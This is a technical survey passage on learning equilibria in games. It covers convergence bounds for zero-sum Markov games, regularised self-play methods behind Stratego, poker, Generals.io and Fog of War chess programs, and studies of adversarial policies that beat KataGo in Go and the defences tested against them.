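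In October, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) improved the rate to about t^(−1/4) under the same conditions. Halving the gap now takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data, and the dependence on L falls to (L + 1)^(1/4). The bound holds with high probability at all steps simultaneously. Wei and colleagues' result translates into a rate of t^(−1/8), but only for the final policies of a run planned in advance.

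Cai and colleagues' algorithm uses one table of values both to average out noise and to define the matrix games that the policies learn to play. Slow updates keep the games stable but leave the values out of date. Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning, uses one table, w, to define the matrix games and another, z, to keep a moving average of recent results. The temperature τ sets the strength of the regularisation.

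1. The players hold w and τ fixed until play has passed through every state at least once. Otherwise the matrix game in a rarely visited state could change many times between two updates of the policy there.
2. At each visit, a player updates its policy for that state from its own reward and the value of the next state in w. A penalty of −Σ log p(a), multiplied by a factor that depends on τ, keeps the probabilities p(a) away from zero, because it grows without limit as any of them gets small.
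3. The same visit updates z, which can change quickly because the policies do not use it.
4. Once play has covered every state, each value in w moves towards the one in z by β times the difference between them, with differences larger than τ counted as τ. If w is 0.5, z is 0.7 and τ is 0.1, the value moves by 0.1β instead of 0.2β.
5. The players lower τ, but by less if w is still far from z.

The last step keeps the regularisation from weakening before the values are accurate enough. Both players see the same states and can work out the same rewards, so if their tables start identical, they stay identical without communication.

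The exponent comes from counting these rounds. The duality gap is roughly proportional to τ. Once τ is small, the step size β is proportional to τ⁴, so each round lowers τ by an amount proportional to τ⁵. The number of rounds needed to reach a given τ is therefore proportional to 1/τ⁴. Each round lasts about L steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so the gap after t steps is of order t^(−1/4).

There may be little room for a better exponent. Zhang cites a 2025 lower bound of order t^(−1/4), proved by Côme Fiegel and colleagues for matrix games with the same limited feedback. Faster rates are possible in matrix games if the players can see each other's actions. They are also possible if the players know the rules. Ma (2026) reports in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* that regularised methods then reach a gap of ε in a number of iterations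 roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving the gap only about doubles the number of iterations.

### The return of the reachability assumption

The bounds from 2020 hold even if some states are hard to reach, but Zhang's requires that under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some finite L. The learners do not need to know L. Wei and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Cai and colleagues for their main result on Markov games.

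Many ordinary games violate this condition. In Littman's soccer game, if both players always stand still, play never reaches most positions. L also cannot be small in a large game. Reaching S different states takes at least S − 1 steps, so L is at least (S − 1)/2.

Cai and colleagues also have an algorithm for games without this assumption, but its guarantee is weaker. At each visited state, they measure the duality gap as if both players would play perfectly from the next step on. The average of these gaps over time shrinks as t^(−1/10). This implies that the players are close to equilibrium on most of their steps, but they may be far from it in states they rarely visit, so an adversary that steers a policy into those states could still beat it.

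### Opponents that do not cooperate

These convergence guarantees assume that both players run the same algorithm. Bai and colleagues show that probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, against every opponent, almost as much reward as the best fixed policy would have earned against that opponent's actual play. The result applies even to a game with two states and two actions per player. Two learners with this guarantee would also find an equilibrium together.

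The proof uses a problem called learning parity with noise. A learner sees many random strings of bits, each labeled by whether the bits in the same secret positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some of the labels are wrong. The learner must find those positions. Researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on that belief. An opponent that remembers earlier moves can encode this problem in its own moves, so a learner that could always find a best response could also solve the problem.

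The obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data. It remains even if the opponent fixes in advance a memoryless policy for each episode, possibly a different one each time. Cai and colleagues note that V-learning can still earn close to the value of the game against any opponent. However, it isn't guaranteed to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

This also makes a failed attack on a frozen victim weaker evidence of safety if the victim has a memory, because such a victim may have weaknesses that no efficient search would find.

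### From tables to neural networks

The guaranteed amounts of play are large even for a small game. Littman's soccer game has 760 states and five actions per player. If play is cut off after ten steps and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, the Nash-VI formula in the table gives 19 million episodes. But that formula is accurate only for very small ε, because the full bound has a second term, H³S²AB/ε, which comes to about 14 billion episodes here, again without constants and logarithms. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may need much less play in a particular game.

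Bai and Jin note that their results apply only to tabular learners, and they leave learners that generalise between states as an open question. Even the lower bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so no algorithm could learn backgammon in a feasible number of games if it had to learn each position separately. Tesauro's network learned the game because what it learned in one position carried over to others. The tabular bounds cannot show when this kind of learning leads to an equilibrium, or how exploitable the resulting policy will be.

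## Regularised self-play in games with hidden information, from 2021

Cai and colleagues added a small reward for random play to stop their learners from cycling. Other researchers had already begun to use this idea to train neural networks for games such as poker and Stratego, in which each player sees only part of the state. An equilibrium in these games usually requires random choices, and plain self-play tends to cycle around it.

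### Why the value of a move depends on other hands

Suppose a poker player has an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the opponent has a king. The pot holds 2 chips. The player can bet 2 more, and the opponent must then call (match the bet) or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The player loses nothing by always betting with the ace, which wins 2 chips if the opponent folds and 4 if the opponent calls.

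Whether the opponent should call depends on how often the player bets with the queen. Against a player who never bluffs, the opponent folds to every bet, and the player wins only 2 chips with the ace. Bluffing is then profitable, so a learning player starts to bluff with the queen. The opponent learns to call, which makes each bluff lose 2 chips, and the player learns to stop bluffing. The opponent then goes back to folding, and the cycle repeats. At equilibrium, the player bets with half of its queens and the opponent calls half of the bets.

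A program can't avoid this by assuming that the opponent plays the equilibrium and choosing a best reply. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, show why with a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, both players show heads two thirds of the time. If player 1 assumes that player 2 will do this, heads and tails both earn 2/3 on average, so always showing tails seems as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will always show heads, and player 1 will win nothing.

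The formal model for games with hidden information is the partially observable stochastic game, which adds to the Markov game a rule for what each player observes in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each information state, which is everything the player has observed and done so far.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For years the standard way to solve these games was counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. CFR runs a separate learner in every information state. Each learner keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than its policy did, and plays each action with a positive total in proportion to that total. If the totals for three actions are 3, 1 and −2, the next policy plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time.

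Each round is weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that information state if the player tried to reach it, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. With these weights, low regret in every information state implies low regret in the whole game, so the players' average policies approach an equilibrium. The program Cepheus used a faster variant, CFR+, to solve two-player limit Texas Hold'em. Later programs combined similar methods with search and beat professionals at the no-limit game.

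CFR needs a table entry for every information state. Researchers have used it on games with about 10¹⁴ information states by compressing the table, but in Stratego each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways before the first move. Neural versions of CFR have other problems. Some learn from sampled games and have to scale up the results of unlikely ones, which makes the training data very noisy in long games. They also have to reconstruct the average policy, because the latest policy isn't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

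### Changing the game so that learning settles

Regularisation gives each player a reference policy and charges it for moving away. If the players use π and σ, with references π_ref and σ_ref, then the maximising player's reward for the actions a and b becomes

r(a, b) − α log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + α log[σ(b)/σ_ref(b)].

Here α is the strength of the penalty. Choosing an action more often than the reference policy does lowers a player's reward and raises the opponent's by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. As in Cai and colleagues' method, suitable learning rules converge to the altered game's single equilibrium, which usually differs from the original game's.

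To remove the difference, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, trains the policies until they settle, makes them the new references and repeats the process. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with ordinary matching pennies, using α = 0.2 and initial references that almost always show heads. The first-round result below is from their paper, and the next two come from solving the same equations again.

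| | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After the first round | 90% | 26% |
| After the second round | 47% | 39% |
| After the third round | 48% | 50% |

A larger α makes each round settle faster but keeps the result closer to the reference, so the method may need more rounds.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player sees where the opposing pieces stand but learns what a piece is only when it fights. Games often last hundreds of moves. DeepNash learned to arrange and move its pieces by self-play, without human games and without searching through future moves.

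The trained network gave every legal move at least a tiny probability, so it sometimes blundered. An opponent could make waiting moves until that happened. To prevent this, Perolat and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a rule that removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32.

DeepNash learned to bluff. In one game it chased a strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its strongest piece, and the opponent lost a valuable spy trying to capture the scout. In another, DeepNash had lost more material than its opponent but estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because most of the opponent's best pieces had been revealed and none of its own had.

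Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. On Gravon, an online Stratego site, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches and placed third. They also say DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the matches can't establish that, and they call a best response intractable to compute in Stratego.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, put the penalty into the policy update instead of the reward. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy to maximise

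Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

Here q(a) is the expected return from action a against the opponent's current policy, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, called the magnet. The second keeps it close to the current policy π_t, and a larger step size η allows a bigger change. The solution has a closed form:

π_{t+1} is proportional to (π_t · ρ^(αη) · e^(ηq))^(1/(1+αη)).

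In ordinary matching pennies, suppose player 1 shows heads 80% of the time and player 2 shows heads 60% of the time. Heads then earns player 1 an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and tails earns −0.2. With a 50/50 magnet and α = η = 0.5, the two weights are

heads: (0.8 × 0.5^0.25 × e^0.1)^0.8 = 0.789

tails: (0.2 × 0.5^0.25 × e^(−0.1))^0.8 = 0.222.

Dividing each by their sum gives a new policy of 78% heads. Without the magnet, the short-term gain would have moved player 1 to 83%. Player 2 makes the same calculation at the same time and drops from 60% to 46%. Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is small enough compared with α, the distance to the altered game's equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step, which is 1.25 here.

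The altered equilibrium happens to be the true one in this game, but not in Kubicek and colleagues' version with the double prize for tails. There, player 1 should show heads 67% of the time, but with a 50/50 magnet it settles at 53% when α = 0.5 (exploitability 0.13) and at 64% when α = 0.1 (exploitability 0.03). To reach an equilibrium, a learner therefore has to weaken the penalty over time or let the magnet follow the policy. Holeček and Lisý know of no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges under either schedule, although there is one for R-NaD with its moving reference.

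In experiments on small games such as Leduc poker, both schedules produced current policies that were about as hard to exploit as CFR's average policies, or harder, though CFR+ still performed best. In Leduc, magnetic mirror descent needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.08, compared with 200,000 for an earlier regularised method. These experiments applied the update separately in each information state, which the convergence proof does not cover.

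Sokota and colleagues also tested a neural version of magnetic mirror descent in two games too large to compute exploitability easily, so they trained an opponent against each finished policy. Magnetic mirror descent did better than neural fictitious self-play and PPO, but they had tuned its penalty and step size and left the other two methods at their default settings.

### Exact exploitability in larger games

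Magnetic mirror descent has much in common with ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which also raises the expected return, rewards randomness and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had looked weak mainly because nobody had tuned it properly. Researchers expected it to fail, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Many judged it by matches between programs, where cycles of wins and losses make it hard to tell which settings are better. The default settings also come from single-player problems and reward randomness much less than these games require.

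To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games within about 90 seconds. These games have millions of information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. In dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, players don't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn. The last column gives the first player's expected result at equilibrium, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

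| Game | Information states | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice (two dice each, five faces) | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark hex, 3 by 3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 by 3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

Rudolph and colleagues tuned seven algorithms with equal effort, trying 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game and running each combination three times. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times each. Across all games, this took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. PPO, magnetic mirror descent and PPG, a variant of PPO, performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them.

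The method based on regret minimisation was never competitive. PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs of dark hex but did badly in three other games. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD came close in a few cases but usually fell behind. The result for R-NaD suggests that DeepNash's strength did not depend on its more elaborate regularisation.

Rudolph and colleagues don't consider the question settled. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each older family. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a slower one might catch up.

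*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) describes a weakness of policy-gradient methods in these games. PPO estimates how good an action was partly from what happened later in the same game. In a single-player problem, the player's later choices become more predictable during training, but an equilibrium policy remains random. If player 2 shows heads half the time in matching pennies, heads is worth exactly 0 to player 1, yet every game returns 1 or −1. The estimate therefore stays noisy even when the exact value of every state is available.

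Their method, VRPO, trains a second network that sees the hidden information and estimates the return from each possible action. VRPO then averages over all the actions a player could have chosen later, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the action the player chose. In matching pennies, this average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 every time. In three of the five games above, VRPO's exploitability was at least 15% lower than that of tuned policy-gradient methods, with about 5% more computation.

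In two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, VRPO beat the program Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win. The result is also weak evidence about exploitability, since Slumbot's play was not aimed at exploiting VRPO.

### Ataraxos against the Stratego champion

Stratego is far too large for exact measurement, so the next results come from matches. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, applied magnetic mirror descent's combination of penalties to the full game. Their program, Ataraxos, starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both. The program stayed weak if the penalty fell too slowly. A penalty that fell too fast let it improve rapidly at first, but its play lost its randomness, after which it learned little more and was often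 easy to exploit.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also looks ahead during a match:

1. A separate network, trained on the program's own games, proposes likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these guesses, up to 40 moves ahead, and averages its estimates of the resulting positions.
3. It makes one step of magnetic mirror descent for the current decision, using these averages as q, and draws its move from the new policy.

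The guesses assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and a fixed belief of this kind can make a policy exploitable. Kubicek and colleagues point out that taking only one step limits both this damage and the possible improvement. They prove a similar limit for longer training during a match if the magnet stays fixed. In games small enough to check, the extra training substantially improved weak policies and barely harmed strong ones.

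Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the network that guesses the pieces trained for four days on four of them. Training cost a few thousand dollars in total. Self-play took about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and 1/30 as many games.

Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned extra money for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

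The match was a better test of exploitability than most, because a strong player was motivated to find weaknesses in a fixed policy. He did not find one that he could use repeatedly. Still, 20 games are few compared with the millions of steps that a learned adversary can take, and the adversaries that beat simulated robots used tactics no expert would have tried.

### Generals.io without a league

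Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the area around its own territory, and both move every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with PPO and a reward for randomness. During training, the network always played against its latest version, without human games or a league like AlphaStar's.

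An untrained Generals.io player almost never finds the opposing base, so training began with the bases two to six cells apart and gradually moved them to the normal distance. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, warn that such changes can shift the equilibrium, because a player's beliefs about what is hidden depend on how games start. The final stage of training used normal distances, which reduces this concern.

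For matches, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. Averaging weights does not generally average behaviour. Still, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint after the early part of training, by 65 Elo points on average.

Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program then played on the public server for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues call this superhuman play, and the standings support the claim, though even in the better of the two records the program lost about one game in four. Even an equilibrium policy can lose individual games when both players have to guess, so we cannot judge from these losses how exploitable the program is.

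### Obscuro and the alternative of search

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) describe a program for this game, Obscuro, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Obscuro evaluates positions with Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, and does the rest of its computation during the game, without any training by self-play.

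Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million. Before each move, it samples a few hundred of these positions, builds a small game from them and their continuations, and solves that game with a variant of CFR. It then extends the most relevant lines of play and solves the game again, repeating this until its time runs out. In Stratego, such a list would be far too long to store, so Ataraxos uses its network for guessing pieces instead.

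Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4, although the player could study the first ten games overnight. It also won 97 of 100 games against weaker players and scored 85% against the previous best program. Both Stockfish's evaluation and the search contributed to these results. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude count of material and visible squares, Obscuro's score against the older program fell to 55%, still slightly ahead.

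To keep the search manageable, Obscuro ignores positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this shortcut has no general guarantee. The program also limits randomness by choosing among at most three moves, and often plays the most likely one. With this limit, Obscuro scored 70% against a copy without it, but the copy was not trying to exploit predictable play, so the match does not show whether a trained adversary could.

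## Attacks and defences in Go, from 2022

By 2022 KataGo, the best public Go program, was far stronger than any human, but researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. Beginners could beat that opponent. KataGo was vulnerable even though Go is, in principle, easier to defend than Stratego or poker, because a player never needs to randomise and a program can check its moves by searching ahead.

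### Why KataGo was a hard target

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It learns by self-play with a version of AlphaZero's training loop. The network that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* dates from June 2022 and had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that it played like a weak professional without any search. From about 128 visits per move it was stronger than the top-ranked human, and at 512 visits it was more than 600 Elo points stronger. Earlier attacks had easier targets. The simulated robots were clumsy, and Wang and colleagues place the copy of AlphaZero attacked in *Approximate exploitability* somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

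There was also a theoretical reason to expect the attacks to fail. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become less common among the strongest players. If that held for every possible opponent, only a player about as good as KataGo could beat it.

Wu had already fixed several known weaknesses in KataGo by hand. For example, Go programs often misjudge ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, so KataGo uses a separate hard-coded routine to read them.

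### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues froze the June 2022 network and trained a much smaller one to beat it. They could submit any position to the frozen network and see its output, but they did not use its weights. They changed AlphaZero's method in three ways.

1. The adversary played against the victim instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves.
2. During its search, the adversary's network guided its own turns, but the program drew each reply from the victim's network. Wang and colleagues call this adversarial tree search.
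3. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full-strength victim, so it first played early versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Against the final network, the victim's search also grew in steps, eventually to 131,072 visits.

The second change lets the adversary find moves that work only against this victim. Suppose a move wins if the victim passes and loses otherwise. An ordinary search would find the refutation and value the move near −1. If the victim's network passes 90% of the time, adversarial tree search values the same move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

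These replies come from the victim's network alone, although in a match the victim also searches. Simulating that search would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues usually left it out and accepted less accurate replies. The adversary sometimes lost games as a result. In four of ten losses they examined, the adversary could have made a winning capture but didn't, in some cases because it had predicted that the victim would not defend.

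### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's June 2022 network, which played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which the victim dominates. When the victim passes, the adversary also passes, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on points. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones, so the scattered stones prevent much of the victim's territory from counting. After its last move, the victim's network predicted a win by 134 points on average, but the adversary's next move ended the game and the victim lost by 86.

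As in the earlier attack on the copy of AlphaZero, human players would have judged the victim the winner. Some critics therefore suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned or been configured to play like a human. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its human-style options, and that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of the training games used these rules, depending on how strictly one counts.

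The reply shows that KataGo did lose under rules it knew. However, a little search defeats the attack. The adversary won 15% of games when the victim used 8 visits and could not exploit a victim that used 32 or more.

Wang and colleagues then patched the victim to stop it from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the attack on this version, and the new adversary found a weakness that does not depend on the scoring rules.

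### The cyclic attack

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills all of a group's liberties captures every stone in it.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first places a few stones that the victim surrounds. The adversary then surrounds the victim's ring from outside, trapping it between the inner and outer stones, and captures it once its liberties run out. Until late in the attack, the victim can usually escape by capturing some of the adversary's stones.

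In one game that Wang and colleagues annotate, the victim estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of stones that looked dead, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the victim's ring of stones. The victim could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. The victim's network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

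The table gives the results against the June 2022 network without the patch. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search therefore helps, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on ten decisive positions from games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against a victim with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The finished adversary had learned to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from its wins against a victim with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

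This adversary needed far more training than the first, about 14% as much as KataGo by the original estimate and 10% by a later one. An earlier version, with roughly half that training, won 94% of games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

### Beginners beat the adversary that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without retraining, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

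One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned from the adversary's games to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on the KGS Go server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several more programs the same way, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable ones.

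The adversary plays badly against humans. A researcher who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies when its opponents were human, which may have lost it some games. The results form a cycle in which novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats novices.

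This counts against the idea that cycles disappear at high skill. With only these three players, the equilibrium uses each about a third of the time, so a novice would share the top layer of Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top with KataGo. Adding a professional would remove the novice from that layer, but the adversary would stay because it is the only player that beats KataGo.

The spinning-top shape may still describe players who try to play well in general, such as the xiangqi players in *JiangJun*. Wang and colleagues themselves assume that ratings are transitive when they estimate KataGo's strength. A high rating predicts a player's results against other rated players, but it does not limit how often an opponent trained to beat that player can win.

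### Training KataGo on the attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, set two goals for a defence. The program should not make losing mistakes that an ordinary player could easily correct, and training an adversary that reliably beats it should take a lot of compute. They tested three defences, one of which KataGo had already adopted.

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. He chose the positions by hand and later raised their share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9% of games even when KataGo did not search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But training the adversary further against the improved networks restored much of the attack's strength, and researchers went on to beat later networks.

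| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
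| May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids moves that would recreate an earlier board position, rather than on a ring. The adversary sets up a spot where the victim needlessly gives away two stones. The victim then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids it, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The network gives away the stones even though its input marks every move that superko forbids. More search largely stops this attack, whose success falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

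KataGo defended well against attacks it had trained on. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December 2023 attacks to its training. By May, the fixed-shape attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. But an attack with another ring shape still beat the May 2024 network, which had received 4.7 times as much training on such positions as the May 2023 network.

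The shares in the table's last column fall partly because KataGo itself kept training. The large-ring attack used 17% as much compute as the June 2022 network's training, but that total includes training inherited from older adversaries. Starting from the 2023 version, the new attack took 293 days on one V100 chip, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, so an attacker who can build on a published adversary needs very little additional compute.

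Pelrine could also copy some of these attacks. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the large ring, while the fixed shape took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo did not search.

KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left them out because attacking them would have required changes to their software, so these win rates do not apply to KataGo's newer networks.

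### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions came from attacks that people had already found. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new ones. They started from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary and repeated two steps nine times:

1. The victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength.
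2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the new victim, until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached a limit on computing.

With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The victims learned to do this quickly and won more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though they rarely won every game. The adversaries took 18 times as much compute as the victims, and several of the later adversaries made little progress.

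The next table shows how the last victim, finished in January 2024, did against three attackers. One is the adversary from the ninth round, which no victim trained against. The other two never trained against the intermediate victims. The "atari" attacker began from a version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, and the "stalling" attacker began from the finished version.

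| Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The atari attacker is named after the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its stones in atari, and the victim fails to capture them in time to save its own ring. The attacker still won 13% of games without any search, so its wins did not come only from searching more than the victim.

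At high visits, the defence clearly helped against the two attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds. Their win rate levelled off at about 5%, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the undefended network. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the original adversary also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly learned to beat strong search. The ninth-round adversary shows that a weakness remained. The defence also reduced the network's general strength somewhat. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was still superhuman but lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

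All the attackers in this experiment built rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences matter little to a human player, who can defend against all the attacks after understanding one, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. The victims generalized poorly from one shape to the next.

### Is the type of network to blame?

Wu offered an explanation based on KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a chain has two liberties at one end and three at the other, the totals add up to five. But if the chain closes into a ring, the total can go round again and count the same liberties twice. The result would be ten instead of five, and the ring would look safe.

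Some evidence fits this explanation. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring consistently removes the misjudgement, even if the inner stones remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring sharply changed the activity of a few groups of units in the network's 26th layer. Training on cyclic positions had altered the same units.

A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. When a reader of a forum discussion asked about other designs, Wu did not know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues trained one for their third defence, using KataGo's methods but only its own self-play games. By January 2024 it played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

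The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board. At 512 visits, it gave White an 80% chance of winning a position that Black should win. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered its estimate to 2%, which was correct. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of this research, Wu agreed that the attack on the transformer still targeted a cyclic group.

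Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness, though they may make it worse. A convolutional network trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, an October 2024 design that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size but still made mistakes.

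The transformer experiment is weaker evidence of how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer had trained for only 563 V100 GPU-days and adapting the adversary took another 409. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

### Scarce data and similar opponents

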